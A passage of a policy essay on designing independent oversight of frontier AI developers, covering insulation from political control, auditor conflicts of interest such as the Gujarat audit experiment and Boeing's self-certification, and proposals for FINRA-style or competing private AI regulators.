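Better evidence should come in 2027. If the centre resumes publication and reports serious flaws in models from companies on good terms with the president, the fear of political control will look exaggerated. If its budget grows but its results stay secret, both sides will have been partly right. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic committee chairs in Congress have promised to investigate AI companies and ties between the White House and industry. The chairs could subpoena the unpublished assessments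 and compare them with what the government did.

### The tools of insulation

Insulation means legal and financial arrangements that make it harder for industry or politicians to direct an agency's decisions. In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the legal scholar Rachel Barkow starts from Olson's point that a few firms organise more easily than the public. Firms can pressure an agency through the president or Congress as well as directly, so insulating it from politicians may also protect it from industry. Barkow argues that lawyers have focused too much on whether the president can dismiss an agency's head, and too little on its funding, its staff's later jobs and its ability to publish information.

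A fixed term lets an official outlast the politician who appointed her, and she doesn't need to please anyone to stay until it ends. The protection weakens if she wants a second term or is looking for her next job. It also doesn't cover vacancies. An acting head like Raman has no fixed term, and a president who prefers a weak leader can leave the post vacant.

Rules against dismissal stop a president from firing an official for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, though they usually allow dismissal for neglect or misconduct. But they protect bad officials along with good ones. If a developer has won over the head of an agency, a reforming president who cannot dismiss her has to wait for her term to end. The rules also don't stop a president from cutting an official's staff or ignoring her reports.

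To capture a board, a developer must persuade a majority of its members. If it has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each of five members, and they decide independently, its chance of winning a majority is only 16 per cent. But if its chance with each member is 60 per cent, its chance of winning a majority rises to 68 per cent, so the board is easier to capture than a single official. A board also gains little from its size if its members all came from the same few developers, because an argument that persuaded one would probably persuade the rest. Members who are outvoted are still useful if they may publish a dissent.

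Separate funding prevents a legislature from punishing an agency through the annual budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices American lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress does not have to approve its funding every year. This arrangement depends on the bureau's head requesting the money, and in February 2025 the acting head told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed none for the next quarter. That summer Congress lowered the limit on what the bureau may draw by nearly half. Fees from regulated firms are another source of funding, but they make an agency dependent on the industry it oversees.

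Industry and government both find it harder to hide a finding when the oversight body has the power to publish it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes the results of its crash tests, so a government official who disliked a result could not easily suppress it, and car buyers can use it even if no regulator acts. But the legislature can restrict this power too. The Consumer Product Safety Commission usually has to give a manufacturer 15 days to comment before it releases information that identifies the manufacturer's product, and the manufacturer can use that time to object or threaten to sue.

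The administration withdrew CAISSI's permission to publish. A legal duty to publish would be a stronger protection. Congress could require CAISSI to publish a summary of every assessment within 30 days of a model's release, and to explain any delay in writing to a congressional committee. The law would need an exception for weapons instructions, which officials could misuse to withhold embarrassing results, though a committee with security clearance could check some of those cases.

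### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and antitrust law, used to have most of these protections. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and its 1914 statute let the president remove them only "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". If nobody left early, a president would fill just under three of the five seats on average in a four-year term, so he might not appoint a majority until near the end. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these grounds. The only reason given in their dismissal letters was that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

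The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the Court held that the limits on removal were unconstitutional. It kept *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed those limits, only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

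Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that such officials use the president's power and "must be responsible to him". Because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, the president's power to dismiss commissioners gives the public some control over an agency that has begun to favour industry. In her dissent, quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the Constitution and long practice allow Congress to limit the grounds for removal. She called the result "a power unknown even to the English Crown". The effect on capture depends largely on whether a developer would find it easier to influence the agency or the president. If the developer has influence with the president, an official who fears dismissal is more exposed to pressure from the developer too.

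The ruling makes it very unlikely that Congress could protect the heads of an AI commission from dismissal if the commission had power to license models or fine developers. The remaining exception might cover a body that only tests models and publishes the results, since such a body gives nobody orders. CAISI would be a doubtful candidate because it also negotiates agreements with developers and defends American companies against foreign regulation. If courts accept the distinction, that is an argument for keeping testing and regulation in separate bodies, since Congress could still protect the heads of the testing body.

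The decision did not remove separate funding or a duty to publish, and it does not let the president dismiss state officials. California and New York could protect the officials who enforce their AI laws if their constitutions allow it. An agency's position can change. For example, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is now a vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill that would establish the centre in law, would offer more limited protection. Transformer argues that a statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of the centre. But it would not have protected Burns unless it also restricted dismissals. The bill calls for a study of whether the centre should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered the departments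 of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth may conflict with safety. Those departments also answer to the president, and War and State might publish even less.

### Giving the public a seat

Insulation is meant to keep pressure away from officials. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed bringing in a third party to balance the pressure instead. They saw benefits in cooperation between regulators and firms. A developer that trusts a regulator may report an accident early, and the regulator may forgive a minor breach so that the developer keeps reporting. But the long relationship and private discussions that build this trust also make capture easier. Moving officials to a new firm every few months would make capture harder, but the regulator would lose the developer's trust.

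Their solution, tripartism, gives a public-interest group three rights. The group can see all the information the regulator has, join the regulator's negotiations with a firm, and take the firm to court under the same law if the regulator won't. The regulator can still forgive a breach, but a group with reason to object will see it do so.

The extra party also makes a corrupt deal more expensive. If a developer would gain $30 million from an official overlooking a failed test, and can win the official over for $12 million, it makes $18 million. If it also has to win over the group at the same price, it makes only $6 million. A second group would raise the total price to $36 million, more than the developer would gain. But a delay to a leading model could cost a developer far more than $30 million, so in AI the better protection is probably the chance that each additional participant will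 speak out.

Firms can capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making its position contestable, so that rival groups can criticise its work and compete to replace it. A group that becomes too friendly with developers should then lose its seat. But somebody still has to judge the contest, and an agency that chose its own critic could pick one that rarely criticises it. Ayres and Braithwaite also recognise the opposite danger, that a zealous group could block a settlement that would benefit the public.

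AI makes the contest for the seat harder to run. A group that sees how a model helped to design a pathogen would need security clearance and could not share what it saw, so its rivals would struggle to show that it had missed something. Whoever fills the seat must also decide which harms matter. A group worried about catastrophe and one worried about discrimination would ask different questions about the same test, and neither could represent the whole public. Funding is another problem, because if Public First held the seat, the regulator would be negotiating with Anthropic in front of a group that Anthropic helps to fund.

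A government can instead pay for a public advocate, an office whose only job is to argue for people who are hard to organise. Most American states have one for electricity prices. When a utility asks to charge more, the advocate's lawyers and economists examine its accounts and oppose the increase if they think it unjustified. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators allowed utilities lower returns in states with such advocates. This suggests a paid opponent can change a regulator's decisions, though the states that created advocates may have differed in other ways, and utility returns are easier to measure than AI safety.

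An advocate for AI would need engineers as well as lawyers, and would compete with the oversight body for them. It might need fewer than that body does, because it could check a handful of important tests and ask why the developer had not run others. The president could probably also dismiss a federal advocate, but a state could set one up for its own AI law.

The Super Intelligence Force offers the public much less than tripartism would. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will "reach out" to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as to AI companies. This outreach gives none of them a right to see test results, attend a meeting or go to court. Reports of its charter name two outside participants, venture capitalist Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

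### A British ministry and a United Nations panel

UK AISI has little formal protection from government or industry pressure. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain. That aim can conflict with the institute's work, because a harsh report on a developer's model might embarrass a minister who is seeking that developer's investment. No statute protects the institute's existence, so ministers were able to rename it and narrow its work in 2025 by announcement. On the same day, they announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services.

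The institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and Transformer reports that the institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Its closeness to the prime minister has not stopped it from finding flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which suggests that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still do good work. The British case is weaker evidence of independence, because outsiders cannot tell what the institute and the developers have left out of the findings they release.

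The institute's staff are civil servants, who must by law be appointed on merit and normally keep their jobs when the government changes. That gives them some security, but it does not require ministers to publish the staff's findings. Parliament could protect the institute further, because Britain has no equivalent of *Trump v. Slaughter*. It has already given stronger protection to the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes forecasts of the public finances. The chancellor needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the office's leaders, and the law gives the office complete discretion over how it does its work. A similar law for UK AISI would make it harder to silence, though ministers might then consult it less.

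The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has to be independent of many governments. The UN secretary-general draws up a shortlist of members and the member states appoint them, although the 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel's first report was timed for a political meeting, on a calendar the panel does not control. They also say it is unclear whether the panel sets its own agenda and whether states can filter its reports.

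A panel on AI can be compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries for policymakers need line-by-line approval from governments. This lets a government weaken a sentence it dislikes, but it also makes the summary harder to dismiss later, because every government has accepted the wording. A panel on AI could keep some of the benefit of government approval and some of the scientists' independence by publishing the scientists' draft beside the approved text, so that readers could see what governments had changed.

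Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, pay for the UN panel. The panel has not published the amounts or conditions of this funding, or its members' financial interests. Tucker and colleagues do not allege capture, but they want full declarations of interests and a standing committee that can exclude members from subjects on which they have a conflict of interest. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

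Their proposals also include structural changes, because disclosure reveals influence but doesn't limit it. A firewall would separate the scientists from their secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy aims. Donors would pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supported a particular report. A large donor could still threaten to leave the pool. If four donors paid equal shares, any one could withdraw a quarter of the budget, so the panel would also need more donors or a reserve large enough to finish its current report.

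## Auditors and regulators paid by the firms they check

Governments that cannot hire enough experts often rely on others to do the checking. They may require a company to hire an outside inspector, let the company's own engineers certify its products, or put an industry-funded private body in charge of the industry's rules. Each arrangement can bring in knowledge and money that the government lacks. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

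An auditor or regulator paid by the firm it checks may come to serve that firm's interests. The risk depends on who chooses the auditor or regulator, who pays it, who sees the results, and whether anyone checks its work.

### Why an auditor might please its client

A third-party auditor is an outside organisation that checks a developer's claims or systems. In most industries the company picks and pays its own auditor, so an auditor known for strictness may lose customers.

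Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years, but will lose it if it reports a serious danger. Reporting the danger then costs the auditor $2 million. If it would lose a licence worth $10 million when caught filing a false report, it gains by hiding the danger unless the regulator has at least a one in five chance of finding out. If the regulator assigned auditors to developers, the developer could not switch to another auditor, and a much smaller chance of losing the licence should be enough to deter the auditor from hiding the danger.

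Credit ratings provide some evidence of this conflict, because companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

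### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, an Indian state that has required audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hired an auditor to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases three times a year and report to the factory and the state's pollution control board. Strict rules required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from serving the same factory for more than three years running, and allowed the board to strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

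The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A common fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
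- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that their readings might be checked. The table gives approximate shares of readings, calculated from the study's estimates.

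| | Old system: auditors | Old system: repeat readings | New system: auditors | New system: repeat readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a factory met the limit in 29 per cent of readings. They often put the false figure just under the limit, where it presumably looked more believable. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent.

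Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Yet the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made almost all the reductions. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over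 ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only at factories the board was ready to punish.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1 per cent of readings. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

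The experiment also doesn't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the new system got all four. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution once they were paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still choose their auditors, repeat readings do little to stop auditors from wanting a reputation for leniency. Random assignment also has little effect when the fee is too low to cover the cost of the measurements.

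In 2012 the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), a body that funds evaluations of development programmes. The board did not put them into effect until January 2015.

Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for factories, because a factory's emissions change from week to week, while a second team can rerun a test on an identical copy of a model. A regulator could have another evaluator repeat a fifth of the tests without telling the first evaluator which ones.

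Random assignment of auditors would be less effective for AI because few organisations can test frontier models. If only three are qualified, a developer can try to stay on good terms with all of them. Paying for accuracy is also harder because two honest evaluators may disagree about how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, whereas Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants against legal limits. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might both choose the most conventional test and miss a danger that a more imaginative test would have found.

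### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has never had enough engineers to inspect every part of every new aircraft. It has long authorised manufacturers' employees to certify much of the work on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it selected, paid and managed the roughly 1,500 employees who did this. The FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

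The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that pushed its nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but the FAA specialists responsible for pilot training did not learn of the change. The sensor gave false readings on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

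Investigators for the House transportation committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work for the FAA. Of the respondents, 39 per cent had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegation was not the only cause of the disaster, because a government engineer given the same incomplete description of the software might also have approved it. But the FAA had too few people to notice how much information it was not getting.

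Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve each employee who certifies work on its behalf. It forbids managers to interfere with these employees and gives them advisers at the FAA whom they can contact directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of software that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical system, it must also review assumptions about how pilots will react.

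Boeing still pays the employees. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of this work had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation.

A developer's own safety team is in a similar position to those employees. It knows the model best, and the company decides its pay and promotions. A regulator that relied on the team could copy the 2020 changes by approving its senior members and letting them report privately to officials. The regulator would also need enough experts of its own to understand their reports.

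### State audit bills and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 would require large developers of frontier models to undergo independent audits. A compulsory audit prevents a developer from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but does not by itself make the auditor independent. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as auditors had under Gujarat's old system. The state could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping a list of qualified auditors and assigning one to each developer for a fixed fee.

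California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol on a public state register and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. This would help the state oversee auditors, but auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though they needed a certificate that the board could revoke. A register deters dishonesty only if someone is likely to discover a false report, and ordinary customers would rarely know enough to complain about one.

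Another California bill, SB 813, would let private organisations certify AI models under public supervision. In a 2025 version, the attorney general would designate these organisations and could withdraw a designation, and a developer with a certificate would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. Developers could still choose their certifier, and the legal defence would make a lenient one more valuable to them. If a certificate saves a developer $50 million in expected damages, the developer can afford to pay far more for an easy test than the test costs to run.

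The White House accord's promise of an external auditor is weaker than any of these bills because the accord does not specify the auditor or the tests and names no agency to check the work. Every company can therefore hire a firm that accepts narrow instructions. Publishing the auditor's contract would let outsiders see how much the auditor had agreed not to examine.

### Evaluators inside the companies

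Amodei and Altman agreed to admit outside evaluators to their companies. These evaluators would be closer to the work than an ordinary auditor. Townhall quotes Amodei promising them "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". He named METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long and dangerous tasks, as an example.

An evaluator working in the company's office can learn about problems months before release, ask the staff who ran a test what went wrong, and notice tests that the company did not run. But the company controls the evaluator's access and can revoke it. It may also insist on confidentiality, so an evaluator could discover a serious danger and be unable to warn anyone outside. The accord's promise that embedded experts may blow the whistle would have little effect unless their contracts named a public body they may tell and guaranteed their access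 for a fixed period if they did.

Daily contact with a firm may also change regulators' judgement. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to review its failures in the run-up to the 2008 crisis. He reported in 2009 that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks. One employee told him that examiners began to adopt a bank's point of view within weeks.

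METR's independence became a political dispute within days. Sacks wrote that it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The Townhall column's evidence for this is mostly about other groups. It says that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the giving of the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, supports three organisations whose leaders publicised a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. It also says that Dustin Moskovitz, a large donor to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first major funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as a participant. The column gives no figure for what either man has given METR.

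METR says that donations fund its work and that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It has disclosed that companies gave it free model access and computing credits. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. These disclosures rule out the simplest conflict, in which an auditor softens a report to keep a paying client. METR still needs developers to give it access, and a donor who owns shares in Anthropic could have an interest in its results even if the company pays nothing. A complete list of METR's donors, and of any shares its staff hold in developers, would let others judge how serious these ties are.

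Developers have also had some control over what METR publishes. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and that this was not true of its other published reports. There is no public evidence that OpenAI used this power to remove a damaging result, but readers cannot tell what METR could have written under a different agreement.

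Neither side has shown that METR's results favour Anthropic. Comparing them with UK AISI's could test Sacks's suspicion. If both bodies ran similar tests on ten models, and METR found fewer problems than UK AISI in Anthropic's models but just as many in the others, the suspicion would have much better support. If their results agreed, METR's ties to donors and staff would matter less.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

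In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a single American body to test frontier models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation. Such an organisation is funded by the firms in an industry and makes and enforces rules for them, usually under a public agency's oversight.

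The body would set thresholds on a group of capability tests, and any model that exceeded them would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could also cover foreign and open models, but less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

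Hassabis wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board, and expects most of the money to come from industry. Developers would help design the first tests. The body would later write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. He does not say how long the move to secret tests would take or whether the public would see the results.

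The proposal quickly gained support. Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who praised it. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. Thomas writes that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC.

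Amodei preferred a public agency, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as "an FAA for AI" with the power to block model releases from its first day. His plan differs less from Hassabis's than it seems to, because the real FAA relied on Boeing's employees. A public agency with too few experts can depend on industry as heavily as a private one.

### How FINRA works

FINRA says it oversees more than 3,200 brokerage firms and 630,000 people who work in the business. Smith (2026), a FINRA official testifying to Congress, described it as a not-for-profit organisation that supports the SEC in overseeing those firms. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join, so it cannot choose a more lenient regulator.

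FINRA gets most of its operating revenue from the firms it oversees. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical newsletter article, cites FINRA's financial report for 2024, in which regulatory revenue from member firms made up $958.8 million of $1.62 billion in operating revenue. Unlike in an ordinary audit, a firm that dislikes an examiner's findings still has to pay its fees. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers raised the common fund, so the results do not show whether a fund paid for by the industry would work as well.

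The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can change them. Firms can appeal FINRA's disciplinary decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court. According to Thomas, FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If two public governors regularly voted with the industry, it would have a majority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls this kind of gradual change "composition drift".

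FINRA's record is mixed. Tech Trenches cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch called the bankers' self-regulation a failure, though the low number could also mean that few of them broke the rules. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that it had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford's fraud years before the scheme collapsed. The SEC had also missed chances to stop him, so public control would not necessarily have protected investors better.

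### For and against a FINRA for AI

Thomas makes the most detailed case for copying FINRA. He says a private body could match what developers pay engineers, and companies' specialists could help it update technical rules quickly. He argues that developers would want it to scrutinise their rivals, and that the government could encourage it to act by threatening to write the rules itself. He also sees the private board as a way to recover some independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president could not dismiss its members.

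That independence would be incomplete, because in Thomas's plan a public agency would approve the body's budget and rules and could veto people chosen for its board. A president who controlled the agency could use those powers against the body. Thomas would limit the agency's right to change rules, require it to give reasons, and let courts review disputes.

His design is also meant to limit the influence of any single developer. Companies that supply computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. If they had $400 billion in revenue from computing, a levy of 0.05 per cent would raise $200 million. That could pay for 100 engineers at $1 million each and leave $100 million for everything else. No developer could cut off the body's funding by refusing to pay. But some of the largest suppliers of computing power, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI, so the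 levy would not fully separate the body from the firms it oversees.

A different part of the plan gives industry too much power. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, but each new independent member would need the support of a majority of the industry members. Thomas wants this rule to produce members whom companies will respect, but companies could also use it to keep out anyone they expected to be strict. Letting the independent members choose their own successors would avoid this, though they might choose people much like themselves.

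Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, wants a smaller role for such a body. His *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that financial history supports using self-regulatory organisations as only one part of AI regulation. He warns policymakers against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published the article. Its head, Wilkins (2026), wants workers and civil society to take part in public oversight, and worries in *Fear Itself* that attention to extreme risks may obscure more immediate harms. That concern would apply even to an industry body that tested honestly, because a body limited to catastrophic risks would have no reason to examine unfair hiring.

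The Council on Foreign Relations article, by former officials of the National Security Agency and NIST and a specialist in digital policy, proposes letting developers pay for shared testing equipment but barring AI companies from funding the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. This addresses the part of Hassabis's plan that gives developers the most influence. Suppose developers help choose 50 hacking tasks and propose that a model is dangerous if it completes 40. Honest testers with excellent equipment would still approve a model that completed 35, even if a model that completed 20 would be enough for attackers. Tech Trenches also calls for independent secret tests from the first day, and for public money instead of fees from developers.

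The problem with public funding is that Congress provides so little of it. A legislature could impose a levy on industry and give the proceeds to a public agency to hire testers. Industry would still bear the cost but would have no seat on the board. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a public regulator the same advantages as a private one, but says it never has.

Some conservatives oppose private regulators for other reasons. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the idea for AI but notes that the newspaper had earlier criticised such organisations as opaque, unaccountable bodies using powers that belong to government. Courts also limit the powers Congress can give a private group, which may not make binding rules without government approval. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the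 SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could ban a model on its own would invite a similar challenge. If a public agency had to review a ban before it took effect, the agency would need enough expertise to decide within days.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, calls it the central limit on private governance of this kind, because competitors may not simply agree on what to sell or when. Congress could let competitors share safety information and follow the body's tests while still barring them from discussing prices.

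### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that the government license several private regulators, instead of creating its own regulator, and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn the public's demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation does not make companies answer to those demands. Under their plan, the government would decide what regulation should achieve, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving it. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations at the time.

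In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes making participation voluntary. A developer that chose a government-approved private regulator and met its higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models, but not from civil rights or consumer law. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that backed SB 813, which takes a similar approach.

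Competition between regulators is attractive in a field with no settled way to test for danger. A single regulator that adopts a poor test imposes it on every developer, but if there were three, one might discover a better test and the others could copy it. Ball also prefers to regulate whole companies instead of individual models, since developers change their models constantly and use some only internally. A private regulator that followed a company through the year could examine how it trains and protects its models as well as what it releases.

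The main drawback is that developers that can choose their regulator can look for a lenient one, as factories in Gujarat did. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this. For example, a government could withdraw legal protection from every customer of a regulator that had lost its licence, which would give careful developers a reason to avoid a regulator with a bad reputation. The threat might be hard to carry out, because closing a regulator used by two of the largest developers would leave both without oversight until they found another.

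Legal protection also appeals most to companies with a lot to lose in court. A start-up with $5 million in assets has little reason to pay for a demanding regulator to avoid a $1 billion claim that it could never pay, so a voluntary system would not cover it even if its model were dangerous.

Governments would also struggle to judge the private regulators by results, because the worst harms are rare. Suppose a strict regulator's customers together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient regulator's customers have a 1 in 200 chance. After five years, there is a 97.5 per cent chance that the lenient regulator's customers have caused none. Its record would probably look as good as the strict regulator's, and its fees might be lower.

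A government could learn more about private regulators by planting flaws for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. Officials could train copies of a model to have hidden dangerous abilities and give each regulator 20 of them, mixed in with harmless copies. If one regulator found 18 of the dangerous copies and another found 10, the government would have evidence that the first was better at detecting them, without waiting for a disaster. The government would need skilled staff to make the flaws realistic, but far fewer than it would need to test every developer's models itself.

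## Designs that keep attention on serious risks

An oversight body can be honest, independent and well staffed, and still spend most of its time on minor questions. Experts at the Environmental Protection Agency found roughly this in *Unfinished Business*, which compared the agency's work with the risks it oversaw. Older regulators have tried several procedures to prevent this problem, and legislators have begun to copy some of them for AI.

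### A mandate limited to safety

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, so a strict safety ruling could delay reactors it was promoting. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and development.

After the split, NRC staff could hold up a reactor without working against another of their agency's goals, and Congress could judge the NRC on safety alone. But the NRC inherited its staff from the old commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny reported that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices.

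Kemeny's commission also found that the NRC had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe and neglected smaller failures, which develop slowly and depend more on what the operators do. At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Much the same had happened in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. The NRC knew about that event but did not make sure operators elsewhere learned from it. Its mandate kept it working on safety but did not help it choose among safety questions.

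Offshore oil regulation is a second case. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010, the department divided these jobs among a leasing bureau, a safety bureau and a royalty office.

In July 2026 the Interior Department merged leasing and safety again but left royalties separate. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, cites duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff. It also argues that reviews of the Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly blamed the companies' operational failures rather than the agency's structure. Critics counter that an independent commission found dangerous conflicts of interest in having one agency handle both functions, according to *Interior Department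 Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, published by the environmental group NRDC. Both claims can be true, because a company can cause a blowout that a less conflicted regulator might have prevented.

There is little evidence of what the split achieved. The department credits itself with stricter well-control rules, better standards for blowout preventers, more capacity for inspections and independent checks of equipment, all of which remain in force. But it changed the rules and the structure in the same few years, so nobody can say how much the structure contributed. In 2016 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that restructuring at the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. The split also did nothing about the revolving door, since an inspector at a bureau devoted only to safety could still seek a job with a company he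 inspects. In 2010 the department's inspector general had described an inspector who checked four of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

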